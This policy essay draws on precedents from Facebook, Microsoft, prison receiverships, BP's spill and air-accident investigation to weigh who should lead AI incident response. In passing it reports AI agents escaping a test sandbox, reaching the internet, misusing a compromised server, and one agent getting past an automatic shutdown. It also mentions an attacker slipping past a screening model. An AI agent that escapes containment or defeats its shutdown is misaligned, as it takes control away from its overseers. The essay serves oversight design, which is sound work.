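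In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected Facebook data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed his app, but Facebook at the time also let apps gather information about users' friends, so he obtained data on up to 87 million people. He passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015. It asked those involved to delete the data, but didn't notify the affected users until 2018.

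PwC's report for the two years to February 2017 covers the time when Facebook found out about Cambridge Analytica. It concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. The copy that became public in 2018 was heavily redacted, so outsiders couldn't tell whether PwC had known about Cambridge Analytica.

An honest assessor could easily have missed the problem. PwC was checking whether the controls Facebook had described were in operation, and it could rely heavily on what managers told it. If a company's control is that every developer must accept a rule against selling data, an assessor can confirm that they all accepted it without discovering that one of them sold the data. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had enforced its rules unevenly, partly according to how much money a developer brought in. An assessor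 would have had to compare individual cases to notice that.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order, and the FTC redesigned the oversight:

- The assessor has to gather and test evidence and can't rely mainly on managers' statements.
- The FTC can remove the assessor as well as approve the choice.
- The assessor reports every quarter to a new privacy committee of independent directors.
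- Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has to certify that the company is complying, and could face personal penalties for a false certificate.

Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did little to limit how much data Facebook collected.

The assessor under the new order was much more critical. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses that posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC proposed barring the company, by then called Meta, from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have given a private assessor something close to a veto over releases. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged it in court.

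Comparing the two orders gives only weak evidence in favour of an assessor who tests things. The FTC changed several rules at once, a different firm did the work, and everyone involved knew how bad PwC's report looked by then. A longer list of weaknesses also doesn't show that privacy improved, but it gives the regulator something to act on, which PwC's favourable report did not.

### Microsoft's technical committee

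Microsoft had to let outside engineers into its headquarters for more than eight years. A 2002 US antitrust judgment required it, among other things, to describe the protocols Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's servers, so that competitors could make servers that worked just as well with Windows. Microsoft wrote the descriptions, and a technical committee checked its compliance.

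The committee had three members, all software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose one, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid all the committee's expenses. The members could interview employees, read internal documents and study the source code, provided they kept what they learned confidential. They could also hire staff and hear complaints from competitors.

The committee's members couldn't give Microsoft orders or testify in court, and nobody could use their findings in court to enforce the judgment. These rules presumably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but the government would have had to collect its evidence again to take Microsoft to court.

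The committee's best idea was to have its engineers write software from the descriptions and note where it failed. This could expose omissions that someone only reading the documents would miss. The engineers found so many errors that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the material, and it eventually assigned hundreds of people to the job. The judgment was supposed to end in November 2007, but the court extended parts of it to 2009 and then to May 2011, mainly because the descriptions weren't ready.

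The committee also helped settle complaints about finished products. After Google objected to how Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's own desktop search, Microsoft agreed in 2007 to change Vista. A full court case would probably have taken much longer.

It isn't clear how much of the progress was due to the committee. The European Commission was demanding similar information from Microsoft over the same period, and fined the company hundreds of millions of euros for not providing it properly. The committee had better access, but the Commission could impose much heavier penalties. The repair was also very slow. By 2011 much of the industry's competition had moved to phones and the web, where better descriptions of Windows protocols were of limited use. A developer that replaces its AI model every few months would have to finish repairing it in less than half the time.

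The European case also suggests a legal limit on outside monitors. The Commission had ordered Microsoft to pay for an independent trustee with wide access to its staff and source code. In 2007 an EU court struck down that part of the decision, because the Commission couldn't hand its investigative powers to a private person or make Microsoft bear the cost. If the same reasoning applied under the AI Act, the Commission would struggle to impose such a monitor on a developer that hadn't offered to accept one.

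American courts still consider the committee a useful model. In 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, ordered the creation of a technical committee to help carry out his remedies, which include sharing some search data with competitors. Its members must have expertise in fields such as artificial intelligence, software engineering and data security, and can see Google's source code and algorithms in confidence. They can't have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before they join, and they can't work for either in the year after they leave. These gaps are short, but longer ones might have ruled out most of the people who understand the technology.

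### Access, independence and the power to stop work

The outsiders in these cases differed greatly in what they could see and do.

| Case | What outsiders could see | Who chose them | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's aircraft, 2019–2020 | The design, test results and the plane itself | A public regulator | The FAA |
| Boeing's internal reform, from 2021 | Boeing's reports; from 2025, also its compliance programme | Prosecutors oversaw it; Boeing proposed the consultant | Not the prosecutors or the consultant |
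| Cruise, 2023–2024 | Staff, documents and crash data | Cruise and GM | The regulators that issued its permits |
| Facebook, 2012 order | Controls, documents and managers' statements | Facebook, with FTC approval | Not the assessor |
| Facebook, 2019 order | The same, plus the assessor's own tests | Facebook, with FTC approval; the FTC could also remove the assessor | Not the assessor |
| Microsoft, 2002–2011 | Staff, documents and source code | The government and Microsoft | Not the committee; the court could enforce the judgment |

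Access mattered, but testing seems to have mattered more. Even if PwC had seen more of Facebook's policies, it might have learned little by only checking that they existed. The FAA's pilots found a fault by flying a simulator, and Microsoft's committee found errors by trying to build things. An assessor of an AI developer could similarly learn more by trying for a week to escape the repaired sandbox than by reading the repair plan.

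Independence is harder to judge from these cases. Quinn Emanuel was formally the least independent of the outside reviewers, yet it wrote the harshest public report. Cruise probably accepted this because it had lost its permits and needed to regain regulators' trust, and a flattering report would have done little to help. Facebook could keep operating whatever PwC wrote, and had little reason to want a severe assessment. In October 2026, OpenAI was closer to Facebook's position because it could restart its training without anyone's permission.

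A company may therefore investigate itself more frankly when a regulator can stop its work, even if the regulator never appoints an investigator. This is a guess from only four cases, all famous because something went badly wrong. Court judgments and long reports seldom cover companies that repaired a serious fault quickly, with or without outsiders, so these cases probably make company-led repair look worse than it usually is.

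A complete shutdown is also hard to sustain when a company needs income, and Cruise never carried another paying passenger without a driver. The FAA's limit on Boeing's production was milder. Boeing could keep building and selling planes, but no more than 38 a month until the FAA was satisfied with its factories. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after 21 months. During that time, Boeing's managers had a commercial reason to care about quality records, which three years of reporting to prosecutors had apparently not given them.

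## What happened when outsiders took over operations?

Outsiders who take control of a failing institution sometimes improve it a great deal, but the job often lasts far longer than planned, and some takeovers produce no measurable improvement. A court-appointed receiver took over medical care in California's prisons in 2006. Preventable deaths fell sharply over the next decade, but a receiver was still in charge in late 2026. State takeovers of American school districts have not improved test scores on average. Pollution law uses a compromise in which the company that caused the damage does the cleanup and officials can direct the work.

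### How a court takes over

English courts first used receivers to look after disputed property. American judges began putting them in charge of public institutions during the civil rights era, when some school districts resisted integration, and later did the same with prisons and jails.

A receivership usually follows years of broken promises. People harmed by the institution sue, and it settles by promising reforms. Experts or a monitor then report that it hasn't carried them out. The judge issues more detailed orders and may hold the institution in contempt for disobeying the court, which can lead to fines.

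Judge Thelton Henderson set out the legal test for appointing a receiver in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law re Appointment of Receiver* (2005). The two most important factors are whether people face grave and immediate harm and whether milder measures have failed or would be useless. A judge also considers whether more orders would bring only confrontation and delay, whether the institution lacks capable leaders, whether it has acted in bad faith, whether it is wasting money, and whether a receiver could fix the problems fairly quickly. Disobeying court orders isn't enough by itself, and an appeals court in Washington, D.C., once reversed a receiver's appointment because the trial judge had considered only the city's history of ignoring orders.

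The amount of harm matters far more here than in bankruptcy. An institution doesn't have to act in bad faith to lose control, and Henderson declined to find any bad faith. Even a well-meaning institution can lose control if people are dying and it can't stop the deaths.

Receivership is slow because courts must try milder measures first. California's prisoners sued in 2001, and the receiver started work five years later. Even after Henderson announced his decision, finding a receiver and getting him started took more than nine months.

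### California's prison health care

In 2002 California agreed to reform medical care throughout its prisons, and in 2004 it agreed to have an independent body check prison doctors' competence. It came nowhere near meeting the 2004 agreement, even after Judge Henderson gave it more time. By 2005 the system had about 164,000 prisoners and a health budget of more than $1 billion, but 80% of the senior management posts in its health division were vacant. One prison kept its medical records in piles in a trailer whose only light came through a hole in the roof.

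Doctors reviewed about 193 prisoner deaths, mostly from a single year, and judged 34 probably preventable. One doctor estimated that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days. The state barely disputed this evidence. It also admitted that it had not complied with all the earlier orders, as the appeals court noted in *Plata v. Schwarzenegger* (2010).

California's prison officials had little of the inside knowledge that might have justified leaving them in charge, and many people outside the prisons knew how to run a clinic. Officials at headquarters didn't know how many specialised beds their patients needed, and a senior official testified that medical care was not the department's business and never would be.

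Henderson considered several alternatives to a receiver. Contempt fines would have taken time, and he doubted that officials could fix the system even under pressure. A special master, a court official who supervises compliance, would have added little to what the court's experts were already doing. Cutting off the department's funds would have left even less money for patients. The state proposed nothing else and didn't oppose a receiver.

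Judge Henderson's *Order Appointing Receiver* (2006) suspended the prison chief's powers over medical care and gave them to Robert Sillen. Sillen could hire and fire staff, set the medical budget, renegotiate contracts, enter any prison and interview anyone in confidence. The state had to pay for whatever he decided. If a state law blocked his work and he had no good alternative, he could ask Henderson to waive it.

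Prison nurses earned 20% to 40% less than nurses in the private sector, which made vacancies hard to fill. Henderson waived state rules on pay in the same court's *Order Granting Waiver of Law Re Employee Salaries* (2006), whereas a monitor could only have recommended a raise.

The receivership's medical staff reviewed every prisoner's death and judged whether better care would have prevented it or might have done so. Imai (2016) reports the results in *Analysis of 2015 Inmate Death Reviews in the California Correctional Healthcare System*.

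| Year | Definitely or possibly preventable deaths | Preventable deaths per 100,000 prisoners | All deaths per 100,000 prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 66 | 38.5 | 248 |
| 2008 | 66 | 38.8 | 217 |
| 2010 | 52 | 31.2 | 249 |
| 2012 | 42 | 30.4 | 268 |
| 2014 | 24 | 17.7 | 236 |
| 2015 | 12 | 9.3 | 276 |

The reviewers counted about 140 fewer preventable deaths between 2007 and 2015 than there would have been if the 2006 rate had continued. But the rate didn't start to fall until 2009, so the receivership would have looked like a failure after two years. More than half of the total fall came after 2013.

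These figures have a serious weakness, because the people counting preventable deaths worked for the receivership and may have become more lenient. No other state made such a count, so there is nothing to compare it with. The overall death rate didn't fall, but it is a poor measure of medical care, since most prisoners who die have illnesses that good doctors couldn't have cured.

The receiver, who couldn't release prisoners himself, also had help from the courts. In 2009 three federal judges found that overcrowding was the main reason for the poor care and ordered the state to reduce it. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2011, and by 2015 the prisons held about 42,000 fewer people than in 2006. The table's rates account for the smaller number of prisoners, but not for how much easier it is to run a clinic in a less crowded prison.

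In 2018 the receivership stopped counting preventable deaths on the advice of outside experts. Williams, Ahalt and Witt (2018), in *Assessing Medical Systems for the California Prison Health Care Receivership Corporation*, found that leading hospitals no longer asked whether each death was preventable. That question encourages people to look for someone to blame, and many useful lessons come from deaths that nobody could have prevented. Later reviews classify deaths as expected or unexpected instead. The advice was medically sensible, but it ended the count that came closest to measuring the problem the receiver was there to solve.

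The overall death rate is a poor substitute. It reached 443 per 100,000 in 2024 (Imai, 2025, *Analysis of 2024 California Correctional Health Care Services Mortality Reviews*), but drug overdoses and homicides caused more than a quarter of those deaths, and the prisoners were older than before. The national rate for state prisons had also risen, and California's was slightly below it in 2023.

The receiver's office costs far less than what the receiver tells the state to buy. The office cost about $828,000 for the first four months of 2026, according to Kelso's (2026) *Notice of Filing of Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report*. Clark Kelso, who replaced Sillen in 2008, wanted about $8 billion for new buildings. The state refused to provide the money, and by that autumn its lawyers were opposing a contempt motion over it, as the California Attorney General's Office's *Redacted Opposition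 to Motion for Order Adjudging Defendants in Contempt* shows. Health spending in the prisons eventually reached roughly $4 billion a year, though that includes mental health and dental care, and prices have risen too.

Henderson's order said that the receivership would end once the state had the "will, capacity, and leadership" to provide adequate care, a standard with no numerical target. The state asked to end the receivership in 2009, and the court refused. In 2015 the court began having Kelso return prisons to the state one at a time, while he kept authority over the whole system. By June 2026 he had returned 31, three of which have since closed. The last three were still under his control in October, according to Prison Law Office's *Plata v. Newsom*, a summary by the prisoners' lawyers.

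Returning prisons gradually lets the court see how the state manages some of them before it gets the rest back, but it doesn't guarantee good care. Kelso returned the system's main medical prison to the state in March 2026. Within the same four-month reporting period, the state's inspector general rated the prison's care inadequate, though the inspection may have covered months before the return. Kelso can still take a prison back if care gets worse.

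The courts had good reason to be cautious about returning control. An earlier lawsuit had improved medical care at San Quentin prison, and Henderson saw how far it had deteriorated after that court's involvement ended. Improvements at companies have also tended to fade after their monitors left. But a twenty-year takeover has a drawback too, because a generation of state officials has never had full responsibility for prison medicine.

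The improvement also did not spread to mental health care, which the receiver didn't control. A special master had overseen that care in the same prisons since the 1990s. It is now under a separate receiver, a former director of the Federal Bureau of Prisons, according to Prison Legal News' *Ousted BOP Director Appointed Receiver for CDCR Mental Health Care*. She issued California Correctional Health Care Services' *Receiver's First Quarterly Report* in March 2026.

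### Rikers Island

New York City's jails had a court-appointed monitor for a decade before they had anything like a receiver. In 2015 the city settled a lawsuit over guards' violence at the Rikers Island jail complex, and the monitor began checking its reforms. The Legal Aid Society, which represents the prisoners, counts more than 50 reports from the monitor and four further court orders. But in May 2025 Judge Laura Taylor Swain concluded that violence, self-harm and deaths were "demonstrably worse" than in 2015, according to amNewYork's *Ex-CIA officer Nicholas Deml to take over Rikers Island jail operations*.

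Monitors seem to have done better at companies, probably because the companies faced a stronger threat. Nobody could credibly threaten to close New York's jails overnight, and taxpayers would have paid any fine. Another possible explanation is that the city's managers wanted to improve the jails but couldn't, in which case more reports would not have helped.

In November 2024 Judge Swain held the city in contempt for violating 18 provisions of her orders. The following May she decided to appoint a "remediation manager". Six months later she defined the job, rejecting most of the limits the city had asked for. In January 2026, fourteen months after the contempt finding, she appointed Nicholas Deml, who had run Vermont's prisons. Deml and the city still had to agree on his pay and staff (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026).

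Appeals can cause further delay. In November 2026 Prison Legal News reported that the Supreme Court had refused to hear Arizona's appeal against a receivership over its prison health care, but a lower court had put the takeover on hold.

Nicholas Deml replaces the mayor as the main decision-maker on major jail operations at Rikers Island, according to Correctional News' *Federal Judge Names Nicholas Deml to Take Control of Rikers Island Operations*. He reports to Judge Swain and works alongside the city's correction commissioner, who stays in office. Keeping the commissioner means someone with local authority is still involved, but staff may not always know whom to obey.

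Deml has one advantage over California's first receivers. Law360's *Judge Taps Ex-CIA, Corrections Pro To Clean Up NYC's Rikers* reported that New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has promised to cooperate, and City & State (2026) described the commissioner Mamdani chose as reform-minded. But Deml doesn't decide how many people the courts send to him. The Marshall Project (2026) put the jail population at nearly 7,000 in February, back to its pre-pandemic level, and counted at least 14 deaths at Rikers in 2025. It is too early to say whether Deml is succeeding, since he has had less than a year and California's figures took three years to change.

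### School districts

California and Rikers are single cases, but states have taken over enough school districts for researchers to estimate an average effect. In a takeover, the state usually transfers power from the elected school board to an appointed manager or board.

Schueler and Bleiberg (2022), in *Evaluating Education Governance*, studied 35 school districts that 14 states took over between 2011 and 2016. They compared changes in these districts' test scores with those in similar districts that had kept local control. On average, takeover brought no academic benefit. English scores tended to fall in the first few years, and the longer-term effect was unclear.

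The comparison can't rule out that the districts were already heading in different directions. States may also have had other goals, such as balancing a district's budget. Schueler and Bleiberg found that low scores were a weaker predictor of takeover in districts with many Black students, so some of these districts may not have had the problem takeovers are supposed to solve.

Results also varied widely around the average. In Lawrence, Massachusetts, a state-appointed receiver took over in 2012 with power over the budget, staffing and parts of the union contract. He replaced about half the head teachers and arranged intensive tutoring during school holidays. In *Can States Take Over and Turn Around School Districts?*, Schueler, Goodman and Deming (2017) found large gains in maths and small ones in reading within two years. The tutoring seems to have accounted for much of the improvement.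 A district could probably have arranged it without losing its school board, though Lawrence hadn't.

### When the polluter does the work

American law lets the company responsible for an oil spill do the clean-up without leaving it in charge. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska, makes the company pay for the clean-up. A federal official, normally a Coast Guard officer if the spill is at sea, can direct the company's work, and must do so if the spill seriously threatens public health or welfare. If the company does too little, the official can hire other contractors, pay them from a federal fund and send the company the bill.

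A company that disobeys a clean-up order without good reason can owe up to three times what its refusal cost the fund. The law normally caps a company's liability for other people's losses, but the company can lose that cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate. The threat of a takeover can still tempt a company to hide bad news, but this law can make hiding it more expensive than reporting it.

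The law also requires companies to plan for a worst-case spill and arrange equipment in advance. The quality of these plans depends on the people who check them. For example, the plan BP had filed for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses as local wildlife, although none live there.

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and left BP's well leaking almost a mile below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. Stopping the leak took 87 days. Many people wanted the government to take over from BP, but Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral leading the federal response, asked, "To replace them with what?" BP and its contractors had the ships, underwater robots and engineers, and the government had no equipment that could close a well at that depth.

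BP was much less useful as a source of information about the size of the leak. Its first public estimate was 1,000 barrels a day. Government scientists soon raised this to 5,000, which was also far too low, and eventually to more than 50,000. BP had a financial reason to prefer a low figure, since it could be fined up to $4,300 a barrel. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress, admitting that it had withheld and misstated information about the flow.

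The error also affected the repair. In late May BP tried to stop the leak by pumping heavy mud into the well, a method that was unlikely to work if more than about 15,000 barrels a day were escaping. The attempt failed, and better estimates might have persuaded everyone to try something else sooner.

The government could give orders from the start, but at first it had few people who could judge BP's proposals. *Deep Water* (2011), by the national commission that investigated the disaster, found that officials were unprepared to oversee work on a well that deep. Supervision improved once scientists from the national laboratories and the US Geological Survey joined.

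They were especially valuable in July, when BP closed a new cap on the well. The pressure inside was lower than engineers had hoped, which could have meant that oil was leaking underground and might break through the seabed. Allen had to decide whether to reopen the well and let oil back into the Gulf. A government scientist in California, Paul Hsieh, worked through the night on a model that showed how the pressure could be low without a leak. Allen let the well stay closed and renewed his permission a day at a time as new readings came in.

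A regulator could treat the restart of an AI system similarly. It would need much less confidence to grant permission for one day, based on the latest evidence, than to make a final decision. Hsieh could also analyse the readings himself, so nobody had to rely on BP's account of them.

BP kept less control over compensation. In June it agreed to set aside $20 billion and let a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, decide most claims. But BP paid Feinberg's firm, and in 2011 a judge told him to stop describing himself as independent of the company.

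### Superfund

The Superfund programme uses much the same arrangement for polluted land, over decades instead of months. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identifies the companies responsible and chooses the clean-up method. Companies carry out most of the work at sites where the government can find a solvent polluter. The EPA approves their plans and can take over if they perform badly. A company that refuses an order without good reason can have to pay the government's costs plus a penalty of up to three times those costs.

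There seems to be no good comparison of the speed and cost of company-led and government-led clean-ups. EPA tends to lead where the polluter has gone bankrupt or can't be identified, and those sites may have been neglected for longer. A lower cost could also mean either that the company was efficient or that it had argued for a less thorough clean-up.

A known weakness of government leadership is that Congress may not pay for it. The GAO reported in 2015 that Superfund's annual appropriations had fallen from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, adjusted for inflation, and that EPA was completing fewer clean-ups. Company-led sites have their own source of money. However, *The Pace of Progress at Superfund Sites* (Sigman, 2001) found little evidence that EPA had moved faster at the most harmful sites. The interests of liable companies and local residents influenced the pace more.

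General Electric (GE) was a poor judge of whether New York's Hudson River needed dredging, but it did the work capably once the decision was final. Its factories had released toxic chemicals called PCBs into the river until 1977. EPA put the river on its priority list in 1984 but didn't order large-scale dredging until 2002, and GE campaigned hard against it. GE started dredging in 2009, paused while independent experts reviewed the first season, changed its methods and finished in 2015, at a cost of well over $1 billion.

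### Conditions that went with success

Some takeovers end on time. In 1995 a court appointed a receiver, David Gilmore, to run the District of Columbia's public housing agency, which was one of the worst in the country. He had full control of its money and staff, and the federal government scored its performance. The agency came off the government's list of troubled agencies, and Gilmore returned it to local control in 2000.

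| Case | What outsiders could measure | Who controlled money and staff | What would end outside control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California prison medicine | Preventable deaths, until the method changed | The receiver, after disputes with the state | A judge's view of the state's "will, capacity, and leadership" |
| Lawrence schools | Test scores | The receiver | A decision by state officials |
| D.C. public housing | A federal performance score | The receiver | A judge's decision, with the score as evidence |
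| BP's well | Whether oil was escaping | BP, under federal orders | A permanent seal on the well |
| Hudson dredging | PCBs in the mud and water | GE, under EPA orders | A certificate from EPA |

A measurable goal helped in all these cases, but it isn't enough. Every school district has test scores, and the average takeover didn't raise them. Control of money and staff probably matters most where the institution's own rules are part of the problem. California couldn't hire enough nurses until the court waived the state's pay rules, whereas BP was already free to spend money and needed someone to check its figures.

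The condition set for ending outside control seems to affect how long it lasts. Engineers can prove that a well is sealed, but it is far harder to prove that a state has the will to look after its prisoners. The size of the job also matters. Gilmore ran one housing agency, while California's receiver had to cover 33 prisons.

These are a handful of well-known cases, and it is easy to find reasons for success once the outcome is known. Success can also fade. In 2022 federal inspectors found the District's housing agency in serious trouble again, with many homes empty and others unsafe. After more than twenty years, those problems may have little to do with Gilmore's work, but somebody needed to keep checking after he left.

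## Who would lead under the proposals for AI incident response?

The main proposals for AI incident response leave the repair to the developer, much as American law lets an oil company clean up its own spill. They differ over who should investigate, who should check the repair and who should be able to stop the work. An early plan gave all these jobs to the developer. Later proposals bring in a government agency, independent investigators or private auditors. Six large companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026.

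### Plans for the developer to carry out

O'Brien, Ee and Williams published an early plan, *Deployment Corrections*, in 2023. They wanted developers to prepare a range of responses in case a model turned out to be dangerous after release. A developer could bar certain users, limit how much each customer used the model, switch off a feature such as web browsing, or withdraw the model. To be able to do these things, it would have to control access to the model instead of letting people download the weights. It would also need a team to prepare the responses, and an understanding with customers that their access might change suddenly.

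An understanding with customers that the developer may withdraw a model is useful. A hospital that runs its appointments on a model will object loudly if it is suddenly withdrawn, so the developer may hesitate to do it. If the contract allows for withdrawal, the hospital can arrange a backup.

Under this plan the developer finds the cause, chooses the correction and decides when to lift it. Leaving this to the developer was reasonable in 2023, when few governments had staff who could have helped. But cutting off customers would have done nothing about the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were working for OpenAI rather than a customer.

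Developers have since adopted parts of the idea. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safety, OpenAI said it had incident response programmes across key areas of its operations and was improving its procedures for AI safety incidents. The following June, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert about agents misusing a server during a test, but did not recognise it as an incident and let the test continue.

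Several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information with each other about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement works in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, argues for such arrangements in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which stresses getting information to the right people in time. A rival that hears about a failure can protect its own systems, but it has no right to check the first company's repair, and few people would trust it to do so.

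### A government agency to manage the emergency

If a hacker uses a model to attack a power station, the developer can cut off the hacker's access but can't protect the power station. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to set up incident reporting partly for this reason. Officials would coordinate the response to major incidents and then investigate the root causes.

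Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, proposes a fuller version, based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", an evidence-backed argument that the model doesn't pose certain extreme risks. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

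In Ortega's example, a developer has claimed that its model could help with a cyberattack but that its safeguards prevent this. The developer then discovers that someone has used the model to write convincing fake emails to employees of an electricity grid, presumably to bring the grid down.

1. The developer sees that its claim about the safeguards no longer holds. It blocks the attacker's known internet addresses and, six hours after the discovery, calls the agency on an emergency line.
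2. The agency warns the grid company, confirms that the attack hasn't happened yet and passes the attacker's details to the police.
3. Twenty days after the report, with the danger over, the agency begins a root-cause investigation. It obtains the attacker's full exchanges with the model, including the chain of thought, and can run the model itself.
4. The investigators find that the attacker used a new trick to get past a smaller model that screens requests. They vary the wording until they know which parts of it mattered.
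5. The agency orders this developer, and any others that overlooked the danger of fake emails, to add it to their national security cases. It also makes developers test new models against similar tricks before releasing them.

The agency would lead most of the response, but the developer would do the jobs that need speed and inside knowledge. Orders that bind every developer also keep a less careful rival from pulling ahead. Nuclear power offers a precedent for industry-wide measures after a single failure. Ortega notes that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant in the country.

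The definition of an incident is probably the best part of the proposal. The 24-hour deadline would have made no more difference in July 2026 than the deadlines in the state laws. But if OpenAI had needed a written case for its internal tests, and had claimed in it that agents couldn't get out of the sandbox, the unauthorised internet access in May would have been a reportable incident, whether or not anyone thought it was dangerous. An engineer on call can check an event against a written claim much more easily than judge whether it "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, which is the test in the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard.

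However, Ortega's proposed rules cover only models that the public can already use, so they would not apply to a breach during an internal test. He says developers could in principle write their cases for internal use too. He also admits that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, because fewer events would then count as incidents. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

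A harder problem is that the agency may not be able to do the work. Its investigators would need to be skilled enough to attack a frontier model through its internal workings, and Ortega leaves it to others to work out how a government would find such people. Without them, an agency might order the wrong repair for the whole industry. Even in his example, a developer could train its screening model to recognise the tricks in the agency's test set and remain vulnerable to new ones.

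The example is also a fairly easy case for cooperation, because an outsider misused the model and both the developer and the agency want to catch him. A developer whose own agents had attacked somebody would have more reason to argue that no claim had been weakened.

Government would matter most if an agent had copied itself to computers that its developer didn't control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2025, covers how governments and developers should detect such an event, pass on the warning and contain the system. Another RAND paper that year, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, discusses last resorts such as shutting down the internet. These could do enormous damage and might not work. No company could decide to use them on its own, so leaving the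 developer in charge would make little sense at that stage. Its engineers might know the agent's weaknesses better than anyone, though.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would create a federal emergency authority. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill's other main parts are transparency rules, independent audits, incident reporting and limits on state law in three areas. Depending on how courts read those limits, the bill could also reduce the powers of state officials, who have so far done the most to press OpenAI.

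### Independent investigators and a written repair plan

Under METR's July 2026 proposal, companies would first log every case of an agent acting against its developer's or user's intentions, then investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a report that May, using models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With so many cases, the choice of which to investigate matters a good deal, and the proposal relies on the companies to keep the log.

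Independent researchers would ideally lead the investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. They would also ask whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. OpenAI left that question, which is part of verification, out of the inquiry it agreed to. METR accepts that a quick, narrow investigation may have to come first, to give the public the basic facts while the deeper work continues. This is sensible as long as nobody treats the narrow investigation as final.

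METR was asking companies to volunteer. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, asks lawmakers to make much of this compulsory. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, points out that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The brief has seven recommendations:

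1. Developers should have to report near misses.
2. Reporting should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. It should be easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. The rules should specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Governments should try out safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
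7. Developers should have to plan how to fix failures, somebody should check that they carry out the plan, and the rest of the industry should hear the lessons.

Under the first two, the law would have covered the events of May and June. Other industries already have such rules. Ortega cites a Connecticut nuclear plant that had to report in 2024 that a backup radiation barrier had been out of action for eight hours, although the reactor was in no danger.

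A legal duty to admit investigators would also remove much of METR's worry about losing future invitations, though a company that could choose among several approved investigators might still prefer a lenient one. The safe harbour follows Arlen and Kraakman's advice to reward companies that report themselves. It would need limits, because otherwise a company could report early, keep its protection and do very little about the cause.

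The seventh recommendation addresses that danger. It might have had its greatest effect in early July, when OpenAI resumed testing before its leaders knew about the message board. If they had been required to send someone a written repair plan, they would first have had to explain what the agents were using the compromised server for. An outsider would not have needed technical skill to ask that question.

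Checking that a company has carried out its plan is easier than checking that the plan works, and a company can fully carry out a plan that doesn't work. An inspector who visited OpenAI in mid-September would have found an automatic shutdown system in place, as the company had promised. A few days later, an agent reached the internet and the system failed. To discover the fault beforehand, the inspector would have had to trigger a false alarm and time the response.

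### What air-accident investigators do with the manufacturer

People who want independent investigations of AI incidents often point to aviation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board finds the cause of an accident and recommends changes, but has no power to order them. The Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules and can ground aircraft, as it did with the 737 MAX. Separating the two lets the investigators criticise the regulator, which may have approved the faulty design.

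The NTSB can make the manufacturer a "party" to the investigation, along with the airline, the pilots' union and others whose technical knowledge would help. Party representatives, who can't be lawyers or insurers, work under the NTSB's lead investigator, examine wreckage, run tests and see the facts as they emerge. They may propose findings, but the NTSB's staff analyse the evidence without them, and its board members decide the probable cause. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives a company somewhat less reason to dispute the wording.

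USAir Flight 427 shows why the NTSB includes the manufacturer in an investigation but doesn't let it write the conclusion. The Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board. Boeing argued that a pilot had probably pressed the wrong rudder pedal. But a Boeing engineer studying test data noticed that a jammed valve could make the rudder move the opposite way from the pilot's command. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that this was the most likely cause. The NTSB might never have found the fault without Boeing's engineers, but if Boeing had been left to decide the cause, it might never have accepted that explanation.

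In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), RAND researchers warned that the party system could be unreliable in the most complicated accidents, when a manufacturer has a great deal to lose and the NTSB depends heavily on its expertise. They wanted the board to use independent engineers more. Parties also sometimes break the rules. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information about the Alaska Airlines door-panel accident because Boeing had discussed the investigation with reporters, but Boeing remained a party and so still had to help.

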